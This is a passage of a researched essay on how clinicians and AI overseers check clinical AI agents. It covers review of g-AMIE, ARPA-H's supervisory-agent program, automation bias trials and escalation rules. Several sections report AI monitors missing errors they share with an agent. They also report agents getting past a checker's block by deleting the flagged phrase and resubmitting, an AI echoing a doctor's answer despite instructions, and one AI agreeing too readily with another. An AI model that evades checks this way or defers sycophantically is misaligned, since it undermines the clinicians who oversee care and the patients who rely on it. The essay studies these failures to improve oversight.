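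g-AMIE's interviews were good. They covered 64% of the warning signs the examiners had listed, compared with 52% and 40% for the two groups of clinicians. g-AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of cases, compared with 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for the doctors. An AI rater scored diagnostic accuracy, but the physicians who judged the diagnoses also preferred g-AMIE's.

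Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation. The saving is smaller than one might expect when the agent has done the whole interview, partly because g-AMIE wrote long notes, which took slightly longer to review than notes written by people. The 40% figure is a rough estimate because the time for full consultations comes from an earlier study. Those consultations were also typed, so the estimate doesn't show how much time a clinic would save compared with ordinary spoken visits.

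### When the doctor's edits made the diagnosis worse

The independent physicians rated the diagnoses before and after the reviewing doctor's edits. The edits improved the diagnosis in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases, worsened it in 13 and made no difference in 43. When the same reviewing doctors reviewed cases from human clinicians, they improved 12 diagnoses by early-career doctors and 10 by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

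This result raises doubts about any plan that relies on a doctor's approval to make an agent safe. If edits were equally likely to help and to harm, a split as uneven as 13 to 4 would occur only about one time in 20. With so few cases, this is weak evidence that editing does more harm than good, but it doesn't support the usual assumption that an experienced doctor will improve whatever she reviews.

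Vedadi and colleagues suggest that part of the pattern may be regression toward the mean. g-AMIE's diagnoses started out better and had more room to get worse, while the human clinicians' weaker ones had more room to improve. This may well be true, but it is not very reassuring, because agents are getting stronger, and a reviewer who moves every case toward her own level will hold back a strong agent even though she helps a weak one.

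As well as editing for accuracy, the doctors described in interviews how they tailored the notes for patients, other clinicians and billing departments. They often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. A rater who wanted a full explanation might have marked that down, even though a busy colleague would have welcomed it. None of the reviewers had specific training for the task, and training might have improved their results.

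Some useful edits may not have shown up in the ratings, because an edit could matter a great deal to one patient while barely changing an average over 60. g-AMIE sometimes misreported the conversation, about as often as the human clinicians did. In one note, it left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and then treated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely because that pain was missing. Vedadi and colleagues report that the reviewing doctors were consistently able to correct this kind of error. The doctors also added instructions to seek more urgent care.

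The doctors' edits generally made g-AMIE's choice of tests worse but improved its follow-up arrangements. A clinic might therefore get more from its reviewers by asking them to concentrate on follow-up and urgency, and to change a diagnosis or test only when they can point to a specific mistake. Nobody has tested this approach, but it would take less time than rewriting the whole note, which the doctors found mentally demanding.

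A reviewer can also fail because the screen does not offer the action she thinks is right. The doctors wanted to call the patient themselves, order a test or send an ambulance, but they could only send the message or request a follow-up. At K Health, a virtual care company, by contrast, a chatbot conducts the first interview and suggests diagnoses and treatments, and a clinician reads the transcript and then deals with the patient directly. She can ask about anything the chatbot left out, though this uses up some of the time the chatbot saved.

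### A second AI as overseer

Some developers want an AI system to do the routine checking and call a clinician only when necessary. The agent that screens g-AMIE's replies is a simple example because it enforces only one rule. Hippocratic AI's Polaris includes a safety agent that monitors conversations about low-risk matters such as taking medicines as prescribed.

The most ambitious plan comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency whose *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) calls for two kinds of agent. A clinical agent would look after people with heart disease between appointments and could change their prescriptions by itself. A supervisory agent would read what the patient and the clinical agent write, estimate the risk and uncertainty of each proposed action, and either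 let it proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorated, the supervisory agent would switch it to a safe mode. The stated goal is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve an AI's output before it affects care, although participating health systems would still require approval in high-risk situations. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says that more automation is preferable for both agents.

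For a four-year, $62.7 million program, ARPA-H has chosen Atman Health, Tempus AI and UpDoc to build competing clinical agents for heart failure, and Stanford University to build an agent that supervises them. Stanford's system will have three stages, each using more computing power than the last. It will first filter for unusual cases, then apply fixed rules, and finally use an agent that researches individual claims and gives reasons that people can inspect. Working in stages should keep costs down, but if only flagged cases reach the final stage, a mistake in an ordinary-looking case could get through. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages the program, considers the supervisory agent harder to develop than the clinical ones, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*.

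A simulation gives some idea of what such an overseer can do today. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which six agents completed paperwork for invented radiology patients. Many of the files contained a plausible but misleading document, such as a letter that named the wrong side of the body. Before an agent's entry went into the record, it had to pass basic permission checks alone, those checks plus 11 fixed rules, or both plus an LLM that compared the entry with the patient's documents.

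In one case, a CT scan found an unexpected blood clot in the lung, and there was no record that anyone had told the treating doctor. The file also contained an X-ray report from the day before, which noted a phone call about a different finding. The agent tried to list that call in its summary of the CT scan, which could have suggested that the doctor already knew about the clot. A rule blocked the entry because the X-ray report belonged to a different examination. The agent then removed the line and asked for someone to tell the doctor about the clot.

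Overall, the safeguards had a moderate effect:

| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Permission checks only | 19.4% |
| With fixed rules | 16.7% |
| With fixed rules and an LLM checker | 13.2% |

Adding a checker eliminated about a third of the serious errors, but the choice of agent mattered more. With permission checks alone, the serious error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3. A hospital would therefore gain more by replacing a poor agent than by adding a checker to it.

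The safeguards also raised many false alarms. With the rules and the LLM checker together, only 191 of 595 blocks (32%) prevented an actual error. This did little damage in the simulation because the agents could revise a blocked entry and try again. But if every block had gone to a radiologist, the 546 attempts in this part of the study would have produced more than one review per attempt on average, and about two-thirds of the reviews would have been unnecessary. A serious error also remained in 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block, for example because the agent deleted the blocked phrase and resubmitted the rest.

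ADVOCATE's targets would lead to a similar problem. By the end of its second year, the program aims to have clinical agents with a serious error rate below 3% and a supervisory agent that judges their accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. Suppose a clinical agent takes 10,000 actions, 300 of them are seriously wrong, and the supervisory agent correctly judges 95% of the bad actions and 95% of the good ones. It would catch 285 errors, miss 15, and flag 485 harmless actions. Clinicians would have to review 770 cases, of which 37% would be real errors. That is far less work than checking all 10,000, but reviewers may become less careful if they find nothing wrong in most of the cases they receive.

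An overseer that approved all of these actions would be right about 97% of them, but every error would reach a patient. A single accuracy figure can therefore make a useless overseer look reliable, so evaluators need to report missed errors and false alarms separately.

### Why two models may miss the same error

The calculation above assumes that the overseer is as good at catching this agent's errors as it is at catching errors in general. The chance that a serious error gets past both is

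P(agent errs) × P(overseer misses it, given that the agent erred).

If the overseer misses 5% of the agent's 300 errors, 15 go undetected. If it shares the agent's blind spots and misses half of the errors, 150 go undetected. Even then, it might do very well on a test set of errors made by people or other models.

Different AI models probably share some blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when LLMs are wrong, they tend to be wrong in the same way. Their errors are substantially more correlated when the models share a developer or architecture, and when the models are individually more accurate. As models improve, then, a growing share of their remaining errors may be ones they have in common. Using a different type of system may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a study outside medicine, found that LLMs repeated nearly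 all of the confident errors made by another kind of AI judge.

To address part of this problem, ARPA-H requires the teams to develop and train the supervisory agent independently of the clinical agents. This is partly to limit what it calls "AI sycophancy", in which one AI agrees too readily with another. The precaution is sensible, but the teams may still build on similar LLMs because the program does not fund developing one from scratch.

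Two models can also make the same mistake because they read the same record. In the radiology study, the agents had opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts that included one, whether or not they then made a serious error. More than half of the wrong statements cited it as their source. The agents had read the information and accepted it, and the checker, which read the same files, often had no better basis for rejecting it. When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checker with a much more capable model for two of the agents, the number of serious errors did not fall.

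A check is more valuable if it draws on something the agent did not have. If a transfer letter names the wrong side for a collapsed lung, another LLM reading the letter may accept it, but someone who examines the patient or looks at the original X-ray will catch the error. A call to the patient or the pharmacy could reveal a mistake in a medication list. Eminovic and colleagues recommend flagging statements that conflict with another source and having a human confirm a task before the agent closes it, because more than half of the serious errors arose when an agent reported its work as complete. These steps would give the reviewer a specific question to answer, which is easier than judging a whole note.

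Someone also has to decide in advance which actions the overseer may release without a clinician. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) lists this among the questions that hospitals and regulators need to settle, along with how to log an agent's actions and who is accountable when one causes harm. ADVOCATE plans to use clinicians' feedback to improve both agents, but the g-AMIE results suggest that some of this feedback will be wrong. An overseer trained on incorrect edits could learn to block good diagnoses. Before using a clinician's correction as training data, developers should check it against stronger evidence, such as a later test result or the patient's outcome.

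## When experts accept wrong advice and reject right advice

A doctor who reviews an AI's advice can correct its mistakes, but she can also turn its right answers into wrong ones, as some reviewers did with g-AMIE's diagnoses. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. Her final answer is right with probability *h*₁ when the AI is right, and with probability *h*₂ when the AI is wrong. Together they are right with probability

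*a* · *h*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *h*₂.

For example, suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases, and a doctor using it reaches the right answer in 95% of the cases where the AI is right and 30% of the cases where it is wrong. Her final answer is right in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.5% of cases, slightly less often than the AI alone. In 100 cases, she corrects three of the AI's ten errors but replaces four or five of its right answers with wrong ones.

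Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers *h*₂. Under-reliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a machine's correct advice, lowers *h*₁. Reducing one can worsen the other. If a hospital tells its doctors to be more suspicious of the AI, they will probably catch more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice.

### When review helps

The pair does better than the AI alone only if the doctor corrects more answers than she spoils:

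(1 − *a*) · *h*₂ > *a* · (1 − *h*₁).

Dividing both sides by (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*₁) gives

*h*₂ / (1 − *h*₁) > *a* / (1 − *a*).

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the doctor must be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The doctor in the example is only six times as likely. She would pass the test if she corrected more than 45% of the AI's errors, or if she spoiled fewer than one right answer in 30. The test gets harder to pass as the AI improves. If the AI is right 99% of the time, even a doctor who catches every error will make the pair less accurate than the AI alone if she spoils more than about 1% of the right answers.

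Average accuracy can understate the value of review, because some errors matter more than others. The doctor in the example introduces one and a half errors for each one she corrects, but her review would still reduce harm if the errors she corrected were, on average, more than one and a half times as serious as those she introduced. For example, she might catch heart attacks the AI missed but order some unnecessary blood tests. The AI working alone may also be the wrong comparison. If she would have been right only 75% of the time without the AI, her patients are much better off when she uses it and is right 88.5% of the time.

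The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that provides real values for *h*₁ and *h*₂. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table applies the formula to those 40, where the supposed AI was right 70% of the time, and then to an imaginary AI that is right 90% of the time.

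| Radiologists | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Pair, with AI at 70% | Pair, with AI at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% | 74% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% | 76% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% | 79% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the 70% AI, and only slightly. All three groups would do worse than the 90% AI if they treated its suggestions the same way, as the last column assumes. In practice they would probably trust a better AI more, which would raise *h*₁ and lower *h*₂. Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group was wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong.

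### Training does not prevent automation bias

In the summer of 2025, researchers in Lahore tested whether doctors who had studied the weaknesses of LLMs would resist bad advice from one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the randomized trial. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an LLM's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

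The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with errors planted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over all six cases, so if both groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the trial does not show that an AI that makes errors is worse than no AI. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), an announcement of a talk on this research, mistakenly describes the comparison group as unassisted. Good advice can help doctors a lot. LUMS reports that in an earlier trial by the Lahore group, 58 doctors scored an average of 71% with GPT-4o and 43% with conventional resources. A clinic would probably not keep a product that was wrong in half of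 its cases, but rarer errors could be harder to catch because a long run of good advice gives a doctor little reason to stay alert.

The group's next trial tested a remedy. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them seriously wrong. Half of the doctors also saw two cues. One showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. The other rated the recommendation for that case with a traffic light and a number, based on the average judgment of three LLMs from different families. The doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

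This is a promising result for such an inexpensive measure. The trial cannot show which cue caused the improvement, but the traffic light seems more useful because it shows the doctor which cases to examine closely. It works only if the other three models detect the error. Errors that researchers plant in one model's answer are probably easier for other models to detect than errors the models share, so the gain might be smaller in a clinic.

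### How a citation can make a wrong answer convincing

Many clinical tools cite their sources so that doctors can check an answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) examines how doctors use these citations. The researchers' agent, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and textbooks, checks whether it has found enough and, if not, searches again. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited. After judging whether each passage supported CORA's answer, they could change their own.

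Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Much depended on whether they thought at least one citation supported CORA:

| Situation | Response | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, CORA right | Switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right at first, CORA wrong | Kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

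A citation that seemed supportive made doctors more likely to take CORA's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be about the right disease and drug without establishing the answer. Such a passage may be more dangerous than no citation because it gives the doctor the impression that she has checked the advice.

The finding about wrong advice comes from only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. The doctors also rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so doctors the answer had already persuaded may have been more likely to see support for it. An experiment that attached good, irrelevant and contradictory passages to the same answers would show how much the citations themselves contribute.

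The study's counts also provide the values for the formula. CORA was right in about 87.5% of the decisions. The doctors ended up right in 89.6% of those and 33.7% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 82.6%. CORA's advice had raised their accuracy by almost 12 points, but they were still about five points less accurate than CORA.

Explanations in fluent prose can have a similar effect on people without medical training. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles with an AI's help. When an LLM explained the AI's verdict, accuracy rose by 13.4 points if the verdict was right and fell by 21.1 points if it was wrong. Without an explanation, it rose by only 8.6 points and fell by only 14.6. This matters to doctors too, because some patients will arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis.

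Time pressure can make wrong advice more harmful. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct judgment because of its bad advice. They did not do this more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

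An estimate can also move only part of the way toward the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and she settles on 50%, she has moved halfway toward the AI's estimate, giving it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move about 30% of the way toward outside advice, while family doctors in a study of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way toward an AI's. In their own experiment, the AI had nearly as much influence as the expert's first estimate. This kind of over-reliance is harder to notice because the doctor neither accepts nor rejects the advice outright.

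Less evidence comes from ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of doctors who did not. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but the notes would also look alike if the doctors had paid the chatbot little attention.

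### Resisting bad advice by ignoring all of it

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming skin diseases from photographs. Wrong AI suggestions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, which the researchers interpret as resilience. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their own training.

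Wrong advice may have done the physicians little harm simply because they had little accuracy to lose. Without the AI, their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. With an AI that was right about 79% of the time, their first choice was right in only about 33% of cases, far less often than if they had copied it. Medical students did the same task and followed wrong advice more often, which gives some support to the claim that the physicians were resilient. But the physicians' caution made them miss many more right answers than it saved.

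The largest test of under-reliance with real patients took place at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. Earlier work had found that clinicians there made fewer errors when an AI commented on their visits in the background. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, June 2026) tested whether patients also did better.

The trial took place in 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and involved 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use the AI, which ran on GPT-4o, while the other 51 used the same record system without it. The AI read what an officer typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with advice on diagnosis and treatment.

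The main analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients. Researchers phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Six family physicians judged the cases without knowing who had used the AI.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the AI, and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so this could easily be due to chance. There were 14 hospitalizations and deaths with the AI and 17 without it. The reviewers attributed none of these to the AI, although the trial was far too small to rule out rare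 harm.

The AI did improve the officers' notes. When the physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan or the completeness of the note were about 70% higher with the AI. But officers could copy its suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The proportion of patients with a fever who received antibiotics hardly changed.

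The strongest evidence of under-reliance comes from 1,000 red alerts, which warned of critical concerns. The expert panel rated the AI's advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them, and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42. The officers fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and did not follow it in 232. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases.

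Some of those 716 unjustified responses must have followed the advice in part. There would be at least 289 of these even if every response that followed the advice fully or not at all was unjustified. An officer might, for example, change a prescription as the AI advised but not order the test that went with it. A panel reading records may also have missed good reasons for a response, such as a patient being unable to afford the test, but such reasons seem unlikely to explain most of the 716 cases. A useful next trial would ask some officers to give a reason whenever they set aside part of a red alert.

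Under-reliance is only one possible reason why better notes did not clearly improve outcomes. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and Penda already audits its clinicians closely. The researchers had also optimistically planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026) says that detecting modest effects on hospitalization or death could take more than 100,000 patients. The AI cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics, so even a small benefit would be worthwhile.

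### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

Officers without the AI did slightly better in the raw results, but officers with it did better after adjustment. The most likely reason is that the researchers randomized officers, not patients, and the officers' patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the AI and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, perhaps because their patients are sicker, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics.

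An invented example with two clinics shows how this can reverse a result:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 16 of 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the totals because most of its patients came from the clinic with sicker people. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

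The adjusted analysis in Kenya is the fairer one because it mainly compares officers within the same clinic. It also allows for differences between officers, so one officer with many failures does not distort the result. The result corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, and the estimate favored the AI in 14 of the 16 clinics. But it is based on only 196 failures among more than 9,000 people, and the plausible range runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more. The AI may therefore have a modest benefit or none.

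### Should the doctor or the AI go first?

Early results on pairing doctors with LLMs were disappointing. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, summarized in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. Those with access to an LLM scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources.

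Goh and colleagues suspected the physicians did not know how to use the LLM well. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), therefore customized GPT-4 to work with a doctor on the same cases. The customized model compares the doctor's assessment with its own, lists agreements and disagreements, critiques each diagnosis and invites discussion. Of the 70 doctors in the trial, 27 saw the AI's assessment first, and 43 gave their own before consulting it.

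Doctors scored an average of 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI second and 85% when they consulted it first. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of doctors who used it. Everett and colleagues credit the customized design for the improvement, because GPT-4 alone had done about as well in the earlier trial. This is plausible, but their doctors also had more practice with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, against 32% in Goh's trial.

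The three-point difference between consulting the AI first and second could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that most affect a patient, doctors who consulted the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who consulted it second. When doctors consulted it second, their scores for these decisions rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%, although some of the gain may have come from looking at the case again.

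Other evidence favors having the doctor go first. Xu and colleagues classed physicians as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only when the AI was right. Showing the AI's suggestion first increased the share of deferential physicians, by 19 points when an LLM explained the suggestion. That measure is rough, because each physician saw only two or three wrong suggestions and might have got those cases wrong anyway. The order made no difference to final accuracy, and in the abstract of the published version, Xu and colleagues conclude only that showing the AI's suggestion first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". A team at Duke University tested software that looks for swelling and tiny bleeds on brain scans, and found that it often mistook harmless blurs for something dangerous. Doraiswamy and Benioff, one of whom was on that team, therefore advise radiologists to read the scan carefully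 before they turn to the software.

These findings are compatible. Seeing the AI's opinion first probably makes a doctor more likely to follow it, which raises *h*₁ and lowers *h*₂. If the AI is usually right, the rise in *h*₁ matters more and average accuracy improves. The AI in Everett and colleagues' trial was very accurate on the six cases, so the trial favored deference. A hospital that wants its doctors to catch the AI's rare, dangerous errors should care more about *h*₂ and have them form an opinion before seeing the AI's.

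The AI can also defer to the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that when the AI gave its opinion first, its answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in only 3% of cases. This rose to 48% when the doctor's answers were already in the conversation, even though the researchers had told the AI to reason independently. A second opinion is worth much less if it repeats the first. The simplest solution is for the software to withhold the doctor's answer from the AI until both have given their opinions.

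Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice takes longer, because the doctor has to work through the case without help. As a compromise, a doctor using an agent like g-AMIE could read the interview transcript and give her leading diagnosis before seeing the agent's note. The AI could also help her during the visit. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with a live AI assistant and 65% without one.

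### Dividing the cases instead

Some researchers would rather divide the cases than have a doctor and an AI work on each one together. Suppose again that the AI is right 90% of the time, but that this average covers 97% accuracy on the routine four-fifths of cases and 62% on the rest. If a doctor who is right 80% of the time takes the difficult fifth alone, overall accuracy is

0.80 × 0.97 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 93.6%.

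That is better than both the AI alone and the pair in the first example, which scored 88.5%. The doctor also sees only one patient in five, which leaves her more time for each.

Some evidence suggests that doctors and AI have different strengths. Xu and colleagues found that the AI did better when signs of disease were subtle, while people did better when the symptoms were atypical or the image contained something unexpected. Everett and colleagues describe a 2020 study of breast cancer in lymph nodes, in which researchers trained a model to be most accurate where pathologists were weakest and to decide when to defer to them. In Chanda and colleagues' data, someone who could always tell whether the doctor or CORA was right would have scored 94%, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

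Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, reviewed studies that compared doctors, AI and the two together, and found that doctors working with AI did not always do better than the AI alone.

Splitting cases this way requires someone to identify the difficult ones before anyone knows the answer. If the sorting is no better than chance, the example gives 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 88%, which is worse than leaving everything to the AI. Difficult cases that look routine would also go to the AI, with no doctor there to notice. The AI's own confidence is not a reliable way to identify these cases, since chatbots have expressed high confidence while underrating psychiatric emergencies.

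*Beyond autonomy* (2026) argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. It acknowledges that some autonomous systems perform very well, such as ChestLink, which screens chest X-rays with 99.9% sensitivity, but contends that the most sophisticated attempts at autonomy have revealed fundamental limits. The disagreement is partly about the type of work. Dividing cases between AI and doctors makes most sense for a narrow task with a clear answer, where a hospital can measure how often the sorting fails. It is much riskier with a general-purpose agent that handles any complaint. Doctors who saw only difficult cases would also get less practice at recognizing what is normal.

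### Losing the skill to disagree

A doctor can correct an AI only if she can still do the work herself. The best-known evidence that regular use of AI might erode this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń et al. (2025) studied how doctors who were used to this help performed without it.

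Their study, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI at four centers in Poland, some before the centers introduced AI and some afterwards. According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The drop of six percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex. If the patients were otherwise alike, the doctors were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found one. Budzyń and Marcin Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News, in an interview carried by The Hospitalist, that they had thought there might be a small effect. They found the size of the drop especially notable because every doctor in the study had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies beforehand.

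The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, or the doctors may have been busier. ICT&health's *AI “assistance” during colonoscopy may impair endoscopist skills* reports that the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that the doctors had achieved before they had it. Their skills may have declined so far that AI only partly made up for it, but a change in patients or working conditions would explain both figures equally well. The Decoder notes that the study involved only one AI system. It also included no inexperienced doctors, who might lose skills faster or never acquire them.

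Later evidence has not settled the matter. A prospective observational study by Okumura and colleagues was more reassuring about the software's effect on doctors who use it. A stronger design would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for some months and then test all of them without it. If the Polish finding holds up, it would also affect how earlier trials of the software are interpreted. According to ICT&health, Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, thinks those trials may have been biased because the doctors in them had grown used to AI and may have performed worse than usual without it.

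Hospitals can track detection rates in colonoscopy, but diagnostic reasoning has no such routine measure, and scientists who delegate their analyses may lose understanding in ways that are even harder to measure. If a doctor's skill declines, *h*₂ falls, but nobody will notice while the AI is right. Experts have therefore called for regular practice without AI, which would also let hospitals measure how well their doctors work alone. Hospitals could also add a few cases with known errors to the reviews doctors do with AI, and count how many errors the doctors catch.

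## Handing cases to a human, and withdrawing human review in stages

Dividing cases between doctors and AI helps only if the right cases reach the doctor. A clinical agent can do part of this sorting by escalating cases, which means handing them to a human instead of deciding them. Utah is testing whether an agent that renews prescriptions can do this well enough for doctors to stop checking most of its other decisions.

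### When an agent should hand over a case

Suppose an agent has a chance *p* of getting a case wrong, and a clinician has a chance *q* of getting the same case wrong. An error costs *L* and the clinician's time costs *c*. If the agent decides the case, the expected cost is *p* · *L*. If the clinician decides it, the expected cost is *q* · *L* + *c*. The agent should therefore hand over the case when

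*p* · *L* > *q* · *L* + *c*.

For example, suppose an error counts as a loss of 1,000 and the clinician's time on a case as a loss of 10, in the same unit. If the clinician would be wrong 2% of the time, handing over a case has an expected loss of 20 + 10 = 30. The agent should therefore hand over a case whenever its own chance of error exceeds 3%, because its expected loss would then be more than 30.

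Dividing by *L* gives *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*, so the threshold falls as the cost of an error rises. If an error cost 100, as it might with a hay fever tablet, the agent could keep any case with a chance of error up to 12%. If an error cost 10,000, the threshold would be 2.1%, barely above the clinician's error rate. A single threshold for every drug would therefore be too strict for some and too lax for others.

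The rule works only if the agent can estimate *p* for the patient in front of it. Imagine 1,000 patients, of whom 900 are routine, with a 1% chance that the agent gets them wrong. The other 100 have a complication that raises the chance to 21%. The agent's average error rate is then exactly 3%. With the same costs as before, the total depends on which patients it hands over:

| What the agent does | Expected cost |
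|---|---|
| Keeps all 1,000 cases | 30,000 |
| Hands over all 1,000 | 30,000 |
| Hands over only the 100 complicated cases | 12,000 |

An agent that reports a 3% chance of error for every patient is right on average, but the rule then saves nothing, because the whole saving comes from telling complicated cases from routine ones. Keeping a complicated case costs 180 more than handing it over, while handing over a routine case costs 20 more than keeping it. One missed escalation therefore costs as much as nine unnecessary ones, which is a good reason to start with a cautious agent.

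### How well LLMs judge their own certainty

Recent evidence gives little reason to rely on an LLM's stated confidence when deciding which cases to hand to a human. The chatbots in the psychiatric triage test reported high confidence even when they underrated an emergency, so a rule that escalated low-confidence answers would have caught none of those errors.

A specific trigger can be unreliable too if an LLM determines when it applies. ChatGPT Health's crisis message, for example, disappeared when researchers added laboratory values and vital signs to the case. But LLMs sometimes request information they lack. An agent that can identify a missing fact is more useful to a clinician than one that gives a confidence score, because the clinician then has something definite to look for.

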